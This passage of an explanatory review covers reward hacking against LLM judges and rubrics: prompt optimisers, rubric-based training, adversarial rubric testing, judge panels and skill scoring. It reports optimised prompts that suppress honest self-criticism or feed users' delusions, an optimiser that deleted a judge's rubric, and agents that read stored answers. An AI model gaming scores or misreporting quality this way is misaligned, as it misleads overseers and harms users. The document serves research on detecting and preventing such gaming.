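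*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows how selection can first help and then harm, using a small example with five possible outputs. The judge gives its two highest marks, 0.92 and 1.00, to rare outputs that deserve only 0.40 and 0.10. The paper's numbers give these averages:

| Outputs to choose from | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
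| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

When the judge chooses from eight outputs, it mostly helps by rejecting common bad ones, but among a hundred there is usually a rare output that it overrates and therefore picks. Someone who saw only the proxy column couldn't tell when to stop adding outputs.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, and offers an algorithm for choosing how strongly to select. But the pattern depends on which outputs the judge scores wrongly. In a second version of the five-output example, the judge overrates the most common output, and selection lowers the true reward from the start.

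### Why a small edit can do great harm

Prompt editing has no comparable formula, because the length of an edit doesn't determine how much it changes the outputs. Suppose one refund reply in a hundred cites three clauses. A batch of 16 replies will include at least one such reply 15% of the time, so selection can exploit the judge's preference only occasionally. But adding one line to the prompt can make nearly every reply cite three. Raising the probability of an event from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of at least log 100, or 4.6, which is far above the limit for best-of-16.

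Wahi's other paper, the field study *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, includes a real example of similar wording having very different effects. A prompt told an agent to read a reference file, but the agent had no tools for opening files in the tests, and in four cases it kept trying until it ran out of time. Adding a line lower down that told the agent not to try fixed two of the cases. Nearly the same advice fixed all four when it came before the original instruction and explicitly took priority over it.

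Keeping the change in behaviour small does not guarantee safety either. In another example from the theoretical paper, three outputs are equally common and all deserve 0, but the judge gives one of them 1, so the gap between the average judged score and the average deserved score is 0.33. One change makes a correctly judged output much more common, with a KL divergence of 0.28, and the gap falls to 0.15. Another change raises the share of the overrated output from 33% to 40%, with a divergence of only 0.013, and the gap rises to 0.40.

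The paper also gives a limit on how much a change in behaviour can widen the gap. If *M* is the difference between the judge's largest and smallest errors:

change in gap ≤ M × √(KL divergence ÷ 2)

For best-of-2 this limit is 0.31*M*, which could be useful. For best-of-16 it is 0.96*M*, barely below *M*, which is the most the gap can ever change. A team checking whether its optimiser is likely to do harm will therefore learn more from finding out which outputs the judge overrates than from measuring how far the outputs have moved.

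### Experiments with scores that have a known flaw

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested whether a prompt optimiser would find such errors. They ran GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores and measured the true reward separately.

In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list reasons its links might be invalid. A judge scored the chain after reading the whole answer, so admitting a weakness could lose the model marks. The highest-scoring prompt told the model to call every link valid and never express doubt. Its proxy reward was 0.63, but its true reward was 0.24, because half of the true reward was for honest self-criticism. In 92% of answers, the model either offered no self-criticism or immediately took it back.

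Another task used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The proxy reward gave the model credit for following the hint. A model that answered every question correctly would have scored 0.5 on the proxy reward and 1 on the true reward. One optimised prompt scored 0.86 on the proxy reward and 0.40 on the true reward.

In the runs that produced these prompts, the researchers told the optimiser to look for ways to exploit the score. Without that request, GEPA still usually found the exploit on the questions with hints, but did so much less often on the word chains and on the third task, which rewarded the model for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI. On each of these two tasks, only one run in nine produced prompts that exploited the score more than 60% of the time. Biddulph and Carroll suspect that training made the models rewriting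 the prompts less likely to suggest such strategies.

The exploits were usually easy to read in the optimised prompts, so a person could delete them, though in the experiments another model did this. On the word chains, deleting them raised the average true reward from 0.39 to 0.49 and cut the share of answers without honest self-criticism from 47% to 25%. But that model was given a description of the exploit. With only a general definition of gaming, it raised the true reward to just 0.41. Instructions that encourage an exploit can also look harmless. One prompt included an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", which led the model to support users' delusions with pseudoscience.

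The support manager would have the same difficulty. An instruction to cite three clauses is easy to see in a SKILL.md, but it looks like thoroughness to anyone who doesn't know that the judge overrates such citations.

### Failures in ten test suites

In a field study with no planted flaws, Wahi ran prompt optimisers on ten suites of test cases over several months in 2026. Two suites covered commercial contracts (100 and 47 cases), seven covered compliance with company policies (9 to 19 cases each), and one consisted of 54 code repositories. Wahi describes eleven kinds of failure and attributes them to the judge, the scoring program, the reference labels, or an optimiser or agent exploiting the score.

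In the compliance suites, part of the score depended on whether the agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The judge that compared them gave too much weight to certain terms. Guided by the scores, the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change.

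The paper does not report how many cases these percentages cover. No compliance suite has a number of cases that could give exactly 80.0%, so the figures must come from part of a suite or from several combined. Still, an increase this large is hard to attribute to chance, and because defects were measured separately, this is the clearest example of gaming in the study.

A different failure occurred when the optimiser was rewriting the judge's own prompt to bring its ratings of code, from 1 to 5, closer to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria, the judge returned ordinary prose, which the scoring program could not read. The program recorded a 3 whenever this happened, so every repository got 3 for everything. The original judge had given many 4s and 5s, which were further from the reference scores on average, so the mean error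 fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser kept the version without a rubric.

The scoring program could also fail a good edit. For example, one edit changed the format of an agent's answers from a single object to a list. The agent's findings were correct, but the program was written for the old format and crashed, so the edit could get a score of zero.

Another failure began with a wrong label. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from the record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, but the judge compared its answer with the wrong label and counted it as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt. The judge had applied the label correctly, so a better judge would not have prevented this.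 The shop could lose a correct refund rule in the same way if someone recorded the wrong outcome for a test email.

Some perfect scores in early runs came from agents that could read stored answers. Without that access, the same skill passed only 68.1% of cases on one suite.

These incidents come from one author's work with a single model family, and outsiders cannot reproduce them because the systems are private. They show that such failures can happen in practical use, but not how often. The theoretical paper uses several of the same incidents as examples, so it adds no independent evidence that they are common.

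### Checking the gains with another judge

If a prompt's advantage comes only from fitting one judge's habits, that advantage should shrink when a different judge scores the outputs. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on questions from Swiss law exams. They used ProTeGi to optimise prompts for four models, with feedback from either a lenient judge (Qwen3-32B) or a strict one (DeepSeek-V3). The other judge then scored the answers to 2,541 test questions.

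All eight prompts still beat the original prompt by 1.0 to 12.1 points out of 100 when scored by the judge that had not guided their optimisation, so the gains did not depend entirely on one judge. But some carried over poorly. Under the lenient judge, prompts optimised with its own feedback gained 4.2 to 6.7 points, while those optimised with the strict judge's feedback gained 1.0 to 5.8.

The researchers attribute this to the strict judge's comments, which led to narrow rules. For example, one prompt included a rule against discussing two other named articles of the criminal code if a case pointed to defamation. They recommend optimising with a lenient judge. For three of the four models, prompts optimised with the lenient judge scored higher with the strict judge than prompts optimised with the strict judge itself. However, the experiment used only two judges and one optimisation run per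 combination, so the difference may come from something other than strictness.

*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) reports a similar check on a question-answering task. Judges from other model families used reference answers to rescore the outputs of ten prompts from the paper's method and ten from a rival method. The paper's method kept its lead under every judge. Its lead under the original judge was small, with an average of 4.68 against 4.50, but it was evidently not specific to that judge.

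Neither study could detect a mistake that all its judges shared.

### Trying to correct the judge

A team can instead try to remove the mistake. Wahi's code judge was too lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under heavy use, while an expert gave the service 1. Wahi tried to correct the judge in six rounds, measuring its average error and how often its scores exactly matched the reference scores for the 54 repositories.

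| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (original rubric) | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the grades | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | A maximum grade for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Steps for checking its reasoning | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | A maximum grade for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

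In the first five rounds, the judge wrote its score before its reasons. A language model writes one token at a time, so the reasons could justify the score but not affect it. Round 6 reversed the order without changing the rubric. Wahi concludes that fixed constraints on a judge's output work better than advice about what to value, because the judge can ignore advice.

The evidence for this is promising but thin. In round 6, the judge matched the reference scores for 28 repositories, up from 23 in round 5 but only three more than with the original rubric. Each round was a single run. It is also unclear whether the new order would have helped as much with the original rubric.

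*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also gives some support for asking judges to explain their reasons before giving a verdict. When researchers told judges to give a verdict with no explanation, results generally got worse on easier comparisons. On harder ones, weaker models often did much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Asking for reasons first therefore seems a sensible default, but with a very strong judge it is worth testing whether it helps.

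Wahi also tuned a judge prompt on 15 of 54 repositories. The prompt matched the reference scores on 12 of those 15 (80%) but on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%), so it matched on 16 of the 39 repositories not used for tuning (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had become tailored to the 15 examples.

This is probably part of the explanation, but the labels changed too. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the repositories. A model labelled the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. Part of the drop may therefore come from disagreement between two models about code that no person had scored. The six rounds have the same problem because they mostly measured agreement with another model.

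### Checks that outrank the judge

Wahi's answer to these failures is a system called PROCTOR, which treats the judge as an adviser. One component runs the tests and applies edits. Three language models, none of which has any tools, do the rest: a critic explains why cases failed, an optimiser drafts an edit, and a reviewer reads the draft and grades it. An edit then has to pass three gates in order:

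1. A program applies fixed checks. It rejects an edit that adds more than one example, normally one that changes more than two instructions, and any that tells the agent to use outside tools or breaks the required output format. The reviewer cannot overrule a rejection.
2. The reviewer decides whether the edit is general, concise and workable.
3. The program reruns the tests and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases has not fallen.

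This order also saves money because the fixed checks cost almost nothing. In the only run with full records, the three models used about 15,000 tokens and the tests used about 45 million.

The reviewer answers questions that a program can't, mainly whether a rule would still be correct if the team replaced every test case. The £200 limit in the refund skill would still be correct because it comes from the shop's policy, but a £180 limit that the optimiser had inferred from three failed emails would not.

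The reviewer is also a judge, so the optimiser can game it. The optimiser gets up to three revisions after a rejection and can see the reviewer's earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a draft which finally passes may be a better edit or may only suit the reviewer better.

PROCTOR also chooses a fixed set of held-out cases at the start and reports only an overall pass rate for them. On the suite of 100 cases, one optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the study that supports a claim about generalisation. It is encouraging, but the held-out gain is only two cases. The seven compliance suites were too small to have any held-out cases.

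A further safeguard is a canary, a test case that no run can pass legitimately. The first canary was created by accident, when a reference answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no sensible reading would do. A run that passes such a case has probably had access to the answer or exploited a fault in the scoring, so a perfect score leads to an investigation. The manager could add a test email whose stored answer cites a clause that doesn't exist. This case should be left out of the ordinary score, since failing it is correct.

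Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the safeguards recorded 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the edit | 6 |
| The edit told the agent to use outside tools | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| A placeholder replaced the rubric | 1 |
| A run passed a canary | 1 |

The six reversals are the most convincing evidence. The reviewer had approved all six edits, and one had cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But they were caught by rerunning the tests and undoing any edit that lowered the pass rate, which many simpler optimisers also do.

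Some of the other entries are less impressive. The two rejections for too many examples happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three per edit, while the program allowed one. The placeholder is the version that won with an error of 0.92, and the paper says elsewhere that only a person caught it, so it is unclear why it counts as a success for the automatic checks. The study also leaves the comparison with a control optimiser to a companion paper, so the total of 13 does not show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

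The safeguards as described could also miss the clearest case of gaming in the study. The edit that filled explanations with terms the judge overrated was valid and raised the pass rate, so it could pass both the fixed checks and the rerun. Held-out cases would not have exposed it either, because the same judge would have overrated the same terms there. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out, new cases can reveal that a prompt has memorised old ones, but detecting that a prompt exploits the judge requires a different evaluator. The study's evidence came from counting the defects that the agent actually found. The shop could do the equivalent by looking up a sample of orders and checking whether each customer got the right refund.

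## Whether better rubrics or several judges prevent gaming

Fixed checks and held-out cases can miss a mistake that the judge makes every time, and looking up orders by hand is slow. The support manager might therefore want to write a better rubric or add more judges. Most of the controlled evidence on these remedies comes from training models on rubric scores, not from rewriting prompts. This training is a form of reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them against a rubric, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

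Training and prompt rewriting can exploit the same faults in a judge or rubric, so what training studies find about those faults should also apply to prompt rewriting. Their findings on the speed and amount of gaming may not apply, because training makes hundreds of small changes, while a prompt optimiser may try only twenty edits, each of which can change every reply.

### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

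A rubric score can be wrong because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Three reference judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in training, marked the same answers with the same rubrics. Any gap between their marks and the training judge's therefore came from how the judges applied the criteria.

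Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

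By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, all three reference judges rejected most of the new credits it gave. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell slightly to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 0.316. Each combination had only one training run, but models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in exploitation under GPT-4o-mini.

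A model sorted the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases, the judge had credited an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35%, it had credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it had accepted a statement on the right topic that was not the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was similar. The judges credited partly met criteria despite instructions to fail them, which is another reason to give each criterion a single requirement.

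To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model, first with the rubric and again without it. On the 432 questions where neither comparison was a tie, the frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 373 when they had the rubric, but the original model's on 355 when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

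| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted material. During training, the answers nearly tripled in length and included more false claims. A better judge can apply such a rubric more accurately, but it can't add penalties that are missing from the rubric.

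The comparison without a rubric was not entirely neutral, because its instructions asked the judges to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. Lukassen and colleagues also found that recent judges give padded answers lower ratings, so the judges may have preferred the original model partly because its answers were shorter. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Training with the stronger judge limited the decline. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the answers, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points with the stronger training judge and 2.26 with the weaker one.

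The refund rubric has a similar gap. None of its four rules penalises a false statement about when the money will arrive. The manager could add a rule for this, but would have to give the judge the payment records to check such statements.

### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

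judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise is random error. The bias depends on the answer, so a model can collect more of it by changing how it writes.

To observe this, the researchers introduced one known bias at a time. One judge scored the answer normally, and a second added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. The researchers used the normal score as a proxy for true quality. They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on medical questions and instruction-following tasks.

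Gaming appeared in six of the eight runs. After training with the self-praise bias, the medical model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. The other two biases that led to gaming in medicine did less harm, with scores of 43.2 and 44.4.

Gaming began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started early for features about as common in good answers as in bad ones, such as the chosen words, and late for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers early in training. Six runs are too few to establish this pattern firmly.

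Self-praise took over 450 steps to emerge in training, but a prompt optimiser could produce it by adding one line to the prompt, if its search found that line. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to praise itself, it did so in 95% of trials.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looked for gaming by comparing early and late answers, without access to the separate quality and bias scores. It detected gaming in all six runs, while monitors that examined each step in isolation missed it in three. The manager can make a similar comparison by reading replies from the original and latest versions of the skill side by side.

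### Attacking and repairing a rubric

A team can look for a rubric's weaknesses before optimising against it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer must say so. A model writes a rubric from the question and the evidence. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible, honest or not. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 also checks its own answer against a list of permitted and forbidden claims that the rubric-writing model was not given. The rubric counts as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

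One task required an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant the drug had no effect. The attacking answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Across 150 tasks, attackers exploited between 8% and 26% of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models wrote them. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. Attackers never exploited rubrics based on the lists of permitted and forbidden claims on those 45 tasks. This is partly because the same lists defined dishonesty, but it shows that a rubric can resist these attacks if its author knows the trap.

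A general warning helped less. When Qin and colleagues told the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence, the exploitation rate on the difficult tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that checks for dishonesty. With the same 45 rubrics, attacks and scores, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. The test is therefore better for finding faults in a particular rubric than for estimating how common they are. It should use the exact rubric the team plans to adopt, because even rubrics by the same author can differ in whether attackers can exploit them. Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each difficult task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks attackers exploited some of the six but not others.

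Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks like these to repair rubrics. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for up to seven rounds:

1. An attacker writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion but has a serious flaw.
2. The judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another model confirms that the flaw is real and serious.
3. A third model revises the rubric to catch the flaw.
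4. The judge confirms that the answer now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria.

A rubric that only checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. A repaired rubric would check the continent too.

With the repaired rubrics, the judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer, so having a concrete example evidently matters. The rubrics hardly grew, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.36 to 4.66 in one test.

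The researchers then used several kinds of rubric to train three small models. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6% to 24.3% with the repaired rubrics and to 18.2% with the directly written ones. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less gaming, because they infer the reduction from gains that remain after adjusting for length and style.

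This remedy should be easy to use with a prompt optimiser because it changes only the rubric. For example, an attacker might write a refund reply that follows all four rules but never says whether the customer will get the money. The manager could then add a criterion requiring a clear decision. The method still relies on models to identify and confirm flaws, so it can miss any that they all overlook.

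### Separating the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a rubric's errors matter most among the highest-scoring answers. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

old probability × e^(score ÷ β)

A smaller β lets training change the model more. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains about 55 times as much probability as one that scores 0.5. Ranking two poor answers in the wrong order does little harm, since training makes both rare, but scoring a mediocre answer among the best can do a lot of harm.

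To help a rubric distinguish between high-scoring answers, the researchers score a pool of answers, take the top two, and ask a model what distinguishes them. The model turns the difference into new criteria, and the process repeats. The table shows results on medical questions after training with different rubrics, with win rates measured against a stronger version of the model.

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score |
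|---|---|---|
| Written from the question alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair of very good answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four varied pairs of very good answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins, so the win rates may partly reflect its own preferences. The rubrics refined with very good answers also did better on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians. With them, performance still declined in longer training runs, but much later. On pairs of strong answers, the refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 only 48% of the time, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors.

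A prompt optimiser faces the same difficulty once two versions of a skill both get full marks.

### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but ignore a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies only one criterion is therefore rewarded less consistently.

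Suppose one answer uses a trick to lead its rivals by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 2 points for the first answer and 1 point for the second, so training gets a noisier signal from the trick.

The researchers trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to track quality on separate questions. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric, and 16.4 points with about half the criteria dropped. On medical questions, the average score late in training was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with about half the criteria dropped. Dropping about half the criteria therefore slowed the decline but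 didn't stop it. Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a rival method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, which scored 27.0%.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when several of them reward the same thing. If three such criteria each have a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group solved this and gave better results.

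This remedy may not work well for prompts. Training adjusts the model slightly at each step, so a trick that raises the score only half the time is reinforced less. A prompt optimiser accepts or rejects each edit as a whole. Suppose it proposes the same edit, an instruction to cite three clauses, in three separate rounds, and the criterion that overrates citations is active in half of all rounds. There is an 87.5% chance that the criterion is active for at least one of the proposals, and one acceptance is enough to put the edit in the skill.

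### When a panel of judges helps

Averaging several judges works if they make different mistakes, as in the earlier example where one judge overrated extra citations and the other marked them down. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how the benefit depends on the correlation between judges' errors. If each of *J* judges has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is:

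σ² × (1 ÷ J + ρ × (J − 1) ÷ J)

For four judges with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is σ² × (0.25 + 0.375), or 0.625σ². With independent errors it would be 0.25σ². The four correlated judges therefore reduce the variance only as much as 1 ÷ 0.625 = 1.6 independent judges would. The table gives the variance as a multiple of σ².

| Judges | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
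|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

With a correlation of 0.5, no number of judges can bring the variance below 0.5σ².

The remaining error matters more when a program searches for high scores. If the errors follow a bell curve, the judges overrate the winner of *K* candidates by at most √(2 × error variance × ln K) on average, apart from any error common to all the candidates. If each judge's error has a standard deviation of 10 points and the program picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies, this limit is 23.5 points for one judge, 18.6 for the four correlated judges and 11.8 for four independent ones.

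Disagreement within the panel doesn't reveal errors that all the judges share. If four judges all give 9 out of 10 to a reply that deserves 6, the average is still 9. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the reply deserves 9. A manager who checks only the replies on which the judges disagree will miss these shared errors, so the manager should also check some replies that all the judges scored highly.

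The gains were modest in a test with real scoring models. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions, and the scoring models chose one answer per question. Averaging the scores of five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points compared with a typical single model, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 5.8. The panel still chose a correct answer for only 10% of the questions, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. None of the other ways of combining scores, such as taking the lowest, clearly beat averaging. In a separate test, four scoring models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

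These limits may be too optimistic for prompt optimisation. When a search reacts to earlier scores, the limits hold only if the judges' errors stay within the assumed range on each new candidate. An optimiser that reads the judges' comments can steer towards the kinds of reply that all the judges overrate, where their errors fall outside that range.

Detecting an error shared by the whole panel requires evidence from outside it. A single stronger judge is an imperfect source, because random errors in its scores look exactly like errors the panel shares. The training studies that used stronger judges as their reference have the same problem. Two references can solve it if their errors are independent, but two models may not be a good choice. When Afrin and Shihab compared reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths questions and −0.21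 on open-ended ones. For refunds, the order database and a colleague who knows the policy would make a better pair.

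## Whether a score read from a skill's text predicts task success

Checking replies against the order database takes time, but *SkillEval* typically scores a skill's text on six properties in under a second on one graphics processor. *SkillEval* and *SkillCT* both present such scores as a useful early signal of how much a skill helps. Kevin and colleagues argue that scanning a skill is necessary but that only live runs show whether it helps.

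### What the score has to predict

The quantity to predict is skill lift. Kevin and colleagues keep any other installed skills in place, with and without the one under test, and average the difference over several measures:

skill lift = average of (score with the skill − score without it)

The six standard measures, each scored from 0 to 1, are safety, use of the skill, efficiency, accuracy, reaching the goal, and showing the behaviours that the skill's author listed. Across 947 pairs of results from 58 skills and four harnesses, the average score was 0.746 with the skill and 0.533 without it, a lift of 0.213. Lift was positive in 689 pairs, zero in 171 and negative in 87.

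This composite figure overstates the benefit of the skills, because an agent without the refund skill cannot earn marks for opening it or following its workflow. Use of the skill had the largest gain of the six measures, at 0.326. Kevin and colleagues therefore also report the average gain in accuracy (0.143) and reaching the goal (0.217), which is 0.180. This figure is fairer because an agent can get full marks on both measures without the skill. However, automated judges gave most of these marks, and nobody has compared them with marks given by people.

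The choice of tasks also affects lift. *Evaluating AI Agent Skill Performance with NVIDIA SkillEvaluator* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that average correctness rose from 46 to 87 out of 100 across more than 300 of NVIDIA's published skills. SkillEvaluator, a public tool based on the same method, generated the tasks for each skill. This probably favours the skills, because the tasks require what they cover. NVIDIA also evaluates skills before publishing them, so weak ones may be missing from the average. Most skills had only one attempt per task.

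Lift also depends on the agent. In Kevin and colleagues' tests, average lift ranged from 0.09 in one harness to 0.36 in another. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) concludes that a skill's usefulness is a marginal effect on what the agent does by default, not a property of the skill itself. If the shop's agent already looks up every order, rule 1 of the refund skill adds nothing, and nobody could tell this from reading the SKILL.md.

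### Scoring a skill from a model's internal representation

*SkillEval* doesn't ask a judge for a verdict. It uses the lists of numbers, or vectors, with which a language model represents text internally. The method works as follows:

1. Collect pairs of strong and weak skills that differ mainly in one property, such as technical specificity.
2. Feed each skill to Qwen3.5-9B and combine the vectors for the relevant part of the text into one vector per skill.
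3. Subtract the weak skill's vector from the strong one's, and average these differences over all the pairs. The result is a direction that stands for the property.
4. Measure how far a new skill's vector lies along that direction.

In symbols, if *h* is the new skill's vector and *b* is the direction, scaled to length 1:

score = h · b

If each vector had only two numbers, a strong skill at (3, 1) and a weak one at (1, 1) would differ by (2, 0), so the direction would be (1, 0). A new skill at (2.5, 4) would score 2.5 because its second number has no effect. The researchers also remove the part of each direction that varies with document length, and put the scores on a common scale.

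The test used 518 documents, half strong and half weak, that had not been used to find the directions. The scores ranked a random strong document above a random weak one about 87% of the time, averaged over six properties. A predictor based on structural features such as headings did so 64% of the time, and one based on length did so 54% of the time.

*SkillEval* then compared the scores with gains in pass rate on SkillsBench, which uses programs to measure task success. The correlations ranged from 0.779 to 0.787 for five properties: consistency between description and instructions, technical specificity, completeness of the workflow, explicit inputs and outputs, and awareness of failures.

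These correlations are high, but the skills were not an ordinary sample, because half of the 518 documents were chosen or made to be weak. The researchers asked a language model to write some weak skills, collected others online, and made others by damaging good skills. To weaken consistency, for example, they kept a skill's description and replaced its instructions with those of a different skill. A refund skill with instructions for printing shipping labels would fail on almost any task and be easy to spot. The paper does not give the number of weak documents, out of 259, that came from each source.

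The correlation plots divide the skills into the same strong and weak groups, with the weak ones concentrated at the low end. A large difference between the groups can produce a high correlation even if the score can't rank skills within either group. The paper doesn't report the correlation within each group, so it is unclear how much of the 0.78 comes from the difference between them.

The five correlations are also suspiciously similar. The scores differ in how well they separate strong skills from weak ones, with gaps ranging from 0.75 to 1.36 standard deviations, yet they all predict lift equally well. Suppose the five scores are put on the same scale and their average correlation with each other is *c*. The correlation of their average with lift is then:

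0.78 × √(5 ÷ (1 + 4c))

A correlation can't exceed 1, so *c* must be at least 0.51 if all five scores cover the same skills. The scores are therefore not independent evidence, and may largely reflect one general difference between good and bad documents. A model that combined the metrics reached only 0.716. The paper does not explain this drop, but a model with more inputs can overfit.

*SkillEval* also tested whether its scores help a language model revise skills. The average result on a group of SkillsBench tasks rose from 18.6% to 48.1% when the model saw the scores, and to 38.3% when it revised the same skills without seeing them. The scores therefore account for only 9.8 of the 29.5 points gained. That would still be a worthwhile improvement, but the paper gives no margin of error for it.

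### What happened when an optimiser raised the score

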